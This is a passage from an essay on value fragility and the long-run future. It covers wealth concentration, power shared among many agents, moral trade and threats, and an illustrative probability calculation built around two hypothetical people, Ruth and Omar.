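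Patient people may also come to own more of the world. Today, when rich people save and invest more, returns on investment tend to fall and wages to rise, because extra tools add little without more workers to use them. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, argue that this will stop once machines can do all the work. Without strong redistribution, they expect almost everything to end up with the people who were richest at that point, or their heirs, and especially with those who save most and invest for the long run. They think a global, highly progressive tax on capital would be essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality, unless the rich became far more generous.

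A small difference in saving leads to a large difference in wealth if it lasts. Suppose two families start with equal wealth, and one family's wealth grows by 5 per cent a year and the other's by 4 per cent. The first family will own 72 per cent of their combined wealth after 100 years and 99 per cent after 500.

Forethought points out that altruists may save more than others because they care about people who will live later. But a patient person could also be selfish or committed to a misguided ideology, and an early lock-in would leave patient people little time to benefit from saving. Ruth and Omar both think happiness matters equally whenever it occurs, so patience would help them both against people who care less about the future, but a forecaster couldn't use it to predict which of them would get their way.

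### Many agents sharing power

Carlsmith gives a version of value fragility for a future shaped by many agents rather than one person. In this version, an agent, A, has no power, and a large group of other agents shape the future together, each optimising intensely for its own values. If their values on reflection all differ at least slightly from A's, A should expect by default to find the result very low in value. The claim doesn't cover how A would do with a small share of the power.

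One reason to believe it is that the agents might divide up the universe and each optimise its own part. Instead of one maximiser filling the universe with paperclips, a group might fill it with paperclips, staples and thumbtacks, which is no better for someone who wants none of these. Alternatively, the agents might bargain until they acted like a single agent with a combined utility function, which would still differ from A's. Carlsmith thinks both predictions need evidence, and that real agents might affect each other in healthier ways, though he hasn't found a convincing account of how this would help A.

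People may find shared power reassuring because they hope that someone in the group will agree with them. Suppose each powerful agent has an independent 1 per cent chance of sharing Ruth's view of the best experience. If one agent controls the universe, she has a 1 per cent chance of getting everything she wants and a 99 per cent chance of getting nothing. If 1,000 agents divide the universe equally, she gets 1 per cent of it on average, and her chance of getting nothing falls to about 0.004 per cent. Ruth wants as much contentment as possible, so the two arrangements are equally good for her on average. Someone who would be satisfied with a thousandth of the universe would do far better if it were divided.

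A reader of Carlsmith's essay suggested, as another reason for hope, that agents may come to value one another's autonomy. Each would want the others to run their own parts of the universe, and might even help defend those parts. They could still optimise just as intensely within their own borders. The reader was unsure whether this respect would survive reflection. Even if it did, it would help Ruth only if the others thought she was entitled to a part. If she had none, Omar could respect all his neighbours' borders and still leave no room for contentment.

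### Moral trade and threats

Agents who don't care about each other's values may still accommodate them as part of a trade. *Convergence and Compromise*, by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse for Forethought, describes an imaginary society in which most people have ordinary ideas about a good life and a minority are total utilitarians. The majority would be almost completely satisfied with a wonderful Milky Way. The utilitarians want as much happiness as possible and don't mind where it is. If the majority keeps the Milky Way and the minority gets all the other reachable galaxies, both groups get nearly the best future they could have had. This might happen even if one group started with much less power, because each would give up something it hardly values.

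People can also trade by making the same resources serve two purposes. If one group cares only about bliss and another mainly about wisdom, they could create a society of people who are both blissful and wise.

Ruth and Omar are poor trading partners because their values are so similar. Both want every galaxy for the same sort of purpose. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of two people who care about worship but disagree about which god. Each worshipper would probably gain more by trading with an environmentalist than with the other worshipper.

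If Ruth and Omar start with half the universe each and care only about their own favourite experience, each gets half the value they could get from all of it. Even a perfect trade could therefore only double the value each gets. Suppose they both think awe is 60 per cent as good as their favourite experience. Filling the whole universe with awe would then give each of them 60 per cent of the greatest possible value instead of 50. If they thought awe was only 40 per cent as good, they would do better to keep their halves separate.

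Larger groups can gain much more from a weak concern that they share. Forethought imagines a million people who each own a galaxy. Each values simulations of themselves 1,000 times as much as a good they all care about, such as civilisations of happy people. Acting alone, each would fill their galaxy with simulations of themselves. If they all agreed to produce the shared good instead, each would get a million galaxies of something worth a thousandth as much to them, which is 1,000 times better by their own standards.

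But each person would do even better by breaking the agreement while everyone else kept it. Forethought doubts that voluntary contracts can solve this problem. A contract that needs everyone to sign fails if one person refuses, and a contract that needs only 90 per cent gives each person a reason to leave signing to the others. Someone might even change their own values to stop caring about the shared good, so that nobody would ask them to pay for it. Forethought therefore favours spreading power widely under governments that can tax people. Without coordination, spreading power can reduce spending on shared goods, because a million people have far more private desires to satisfy than a single dictator does.

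A dictator's choice might also depend on his decision theory. Some people think their own choices are evidence about what similar agents elsewhere in a very large universe will choose. A dictator who reasoned this way might spend resources on something that all those agents value, since he would then expect them to do the same. Another dictator with exactly the same values might reject this reasoning and spend everything on himself.

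Bargaining also makes threats possible. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat huge numbers of them unless an animal lover hands over resources. The animal lover must then either give up resources to things she doesn't value or risk letting the animals suffer. Forethought warns that if bad things count for much more than good things, the future could lose most of its value even if agents spent only a small share of their resources carrying out threats.

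Ruth and Omar may have less to fear from each other's threats. They both hate suffering, so if Omar threatened to create it, he would be threatening an outcome he considers just as bad as Ruth does. Their similarity makes some threats less believable, though it also leaves them little to trade.

### The value of a surviving future

MacAskill once thought that if humanity survives, the expected value of the future is less than 1 per cent of what it could be. The arguments in *Convergence and Compromise* moved his estimate close to 10 per cent, and after studying them further he settled on between 5 and 10 per cent. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) defines the standard of comparison as a future that goes better than 99.99 per cent of the futures we might expect.

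An expected value is an average, so very different forecasts can produce the same figure. For example, humanity might have a 10 per cent chance of the best future and a 90 per cent chance of a worthless one, or it might be certain to get a future a tenth as good as the best. If no future is worse than worthless, an average of 10 per cent means there is at most a 20 per cent chance of a future at least half as good as the best. MacAskill's figure is a personal judgement about many uncertain questions, and it concerns what is really valuable, or what he would value on reflection. It doesn't measure how much Ruth would like Omar's future.

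### An illustrative calculation

The forecaster could estimate the risk to Ruth by listing conditions that would together make Omar's future nearly worthless to her. The probabilities below are made up to show how the calculation works. The "tolerable amount" is the largest difference in values that would still leave Ruth a reasonably good future if Omar optimised it without trying to provide for her.

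| Condition | Probability, if the conditions above it hold | Result if this probability were 0.1 higher | Result if this condition were certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| They settle on definite values | 0.7 | 0.192 | 0.24 |
| They optimise intensely | 0.6 | 0.196 | 0.28 |
| They differ by more than the tolerable amount | 0.8 | 0.189 | 0.21 |
| They make no provision for each other | 0.5 | 0.202 | 0.34 |

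The probability that all four conditions hold is

0.7 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.168,

or about 0.17. Adding 0.1 to the last probability raises the result most, because that probability is the smallest. Whether Ruth and Omar would provide for each other is therefore the most useful question to investigate if the forecaster is equally unsure of all four figures. But halving any of the probabilities halves the result, so a figure that might be wrong by a factor of five deserves more attention than one that might be wrong by a tenth.

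Each probability has to assume that the earlier conditions hold. Suppose half of all pairs of agents make no provision for each other. Among pairs who meet the first three conditions, the share might be 90 per cent, because people who optimise intensely may be more single-minded than most. The result would then be 0.30. If the thinking that led people to definite values also made them kinder, the share might be only 20 per cent and the result 0.07. Assadi recommends the same method for estimating the chance that none of his three safeguards against an evolutionary future will exist.

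Omar can meet the conditions on the list by acting on any settled values, as in Carlsmith's example of paperclips and staples, even if he wouldn't hold those values on reflection. Suppose half the pairs who meet the first two conditions act on the values they would hold on reflection, and 70 per cent of these pairs differ by more than the tolerable amount, compared with 90 per cent of the other half. The average is 80 per cent, as in the table. If the forecaster counted only the first half, she would get about 0.07 and miss a further 0.09 from the other half. Reflection still matters, because it can change how far apart people's values are.

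The result covers only one way for Ruth to lose nearly everything she values. Locusts might take over, for example, or Omar might build a future she dislikes without optimising it intensely. The total risk could therefore be higher than 0.17.

How much it helps the forecaster to know that Ruth and Omar start with almost the same values depends partly on how much their similarity changes the third probability. Suppose that probability would be 0.95 instead of 0.8 for two people with very different starting values. The result would then be 0.20, so knowing that Ruth and Omar are similar would lower the estimate by only 3 percentage points. But if similar people usually ended up with values close enough to tolerate, the third probability might be 0.1, and the result would be about 0.02. Their similarity could also raise or lower the last probability, because Omar may find it easier to sympathise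 with someone so like himself, but he also has less to gain by trading with her.
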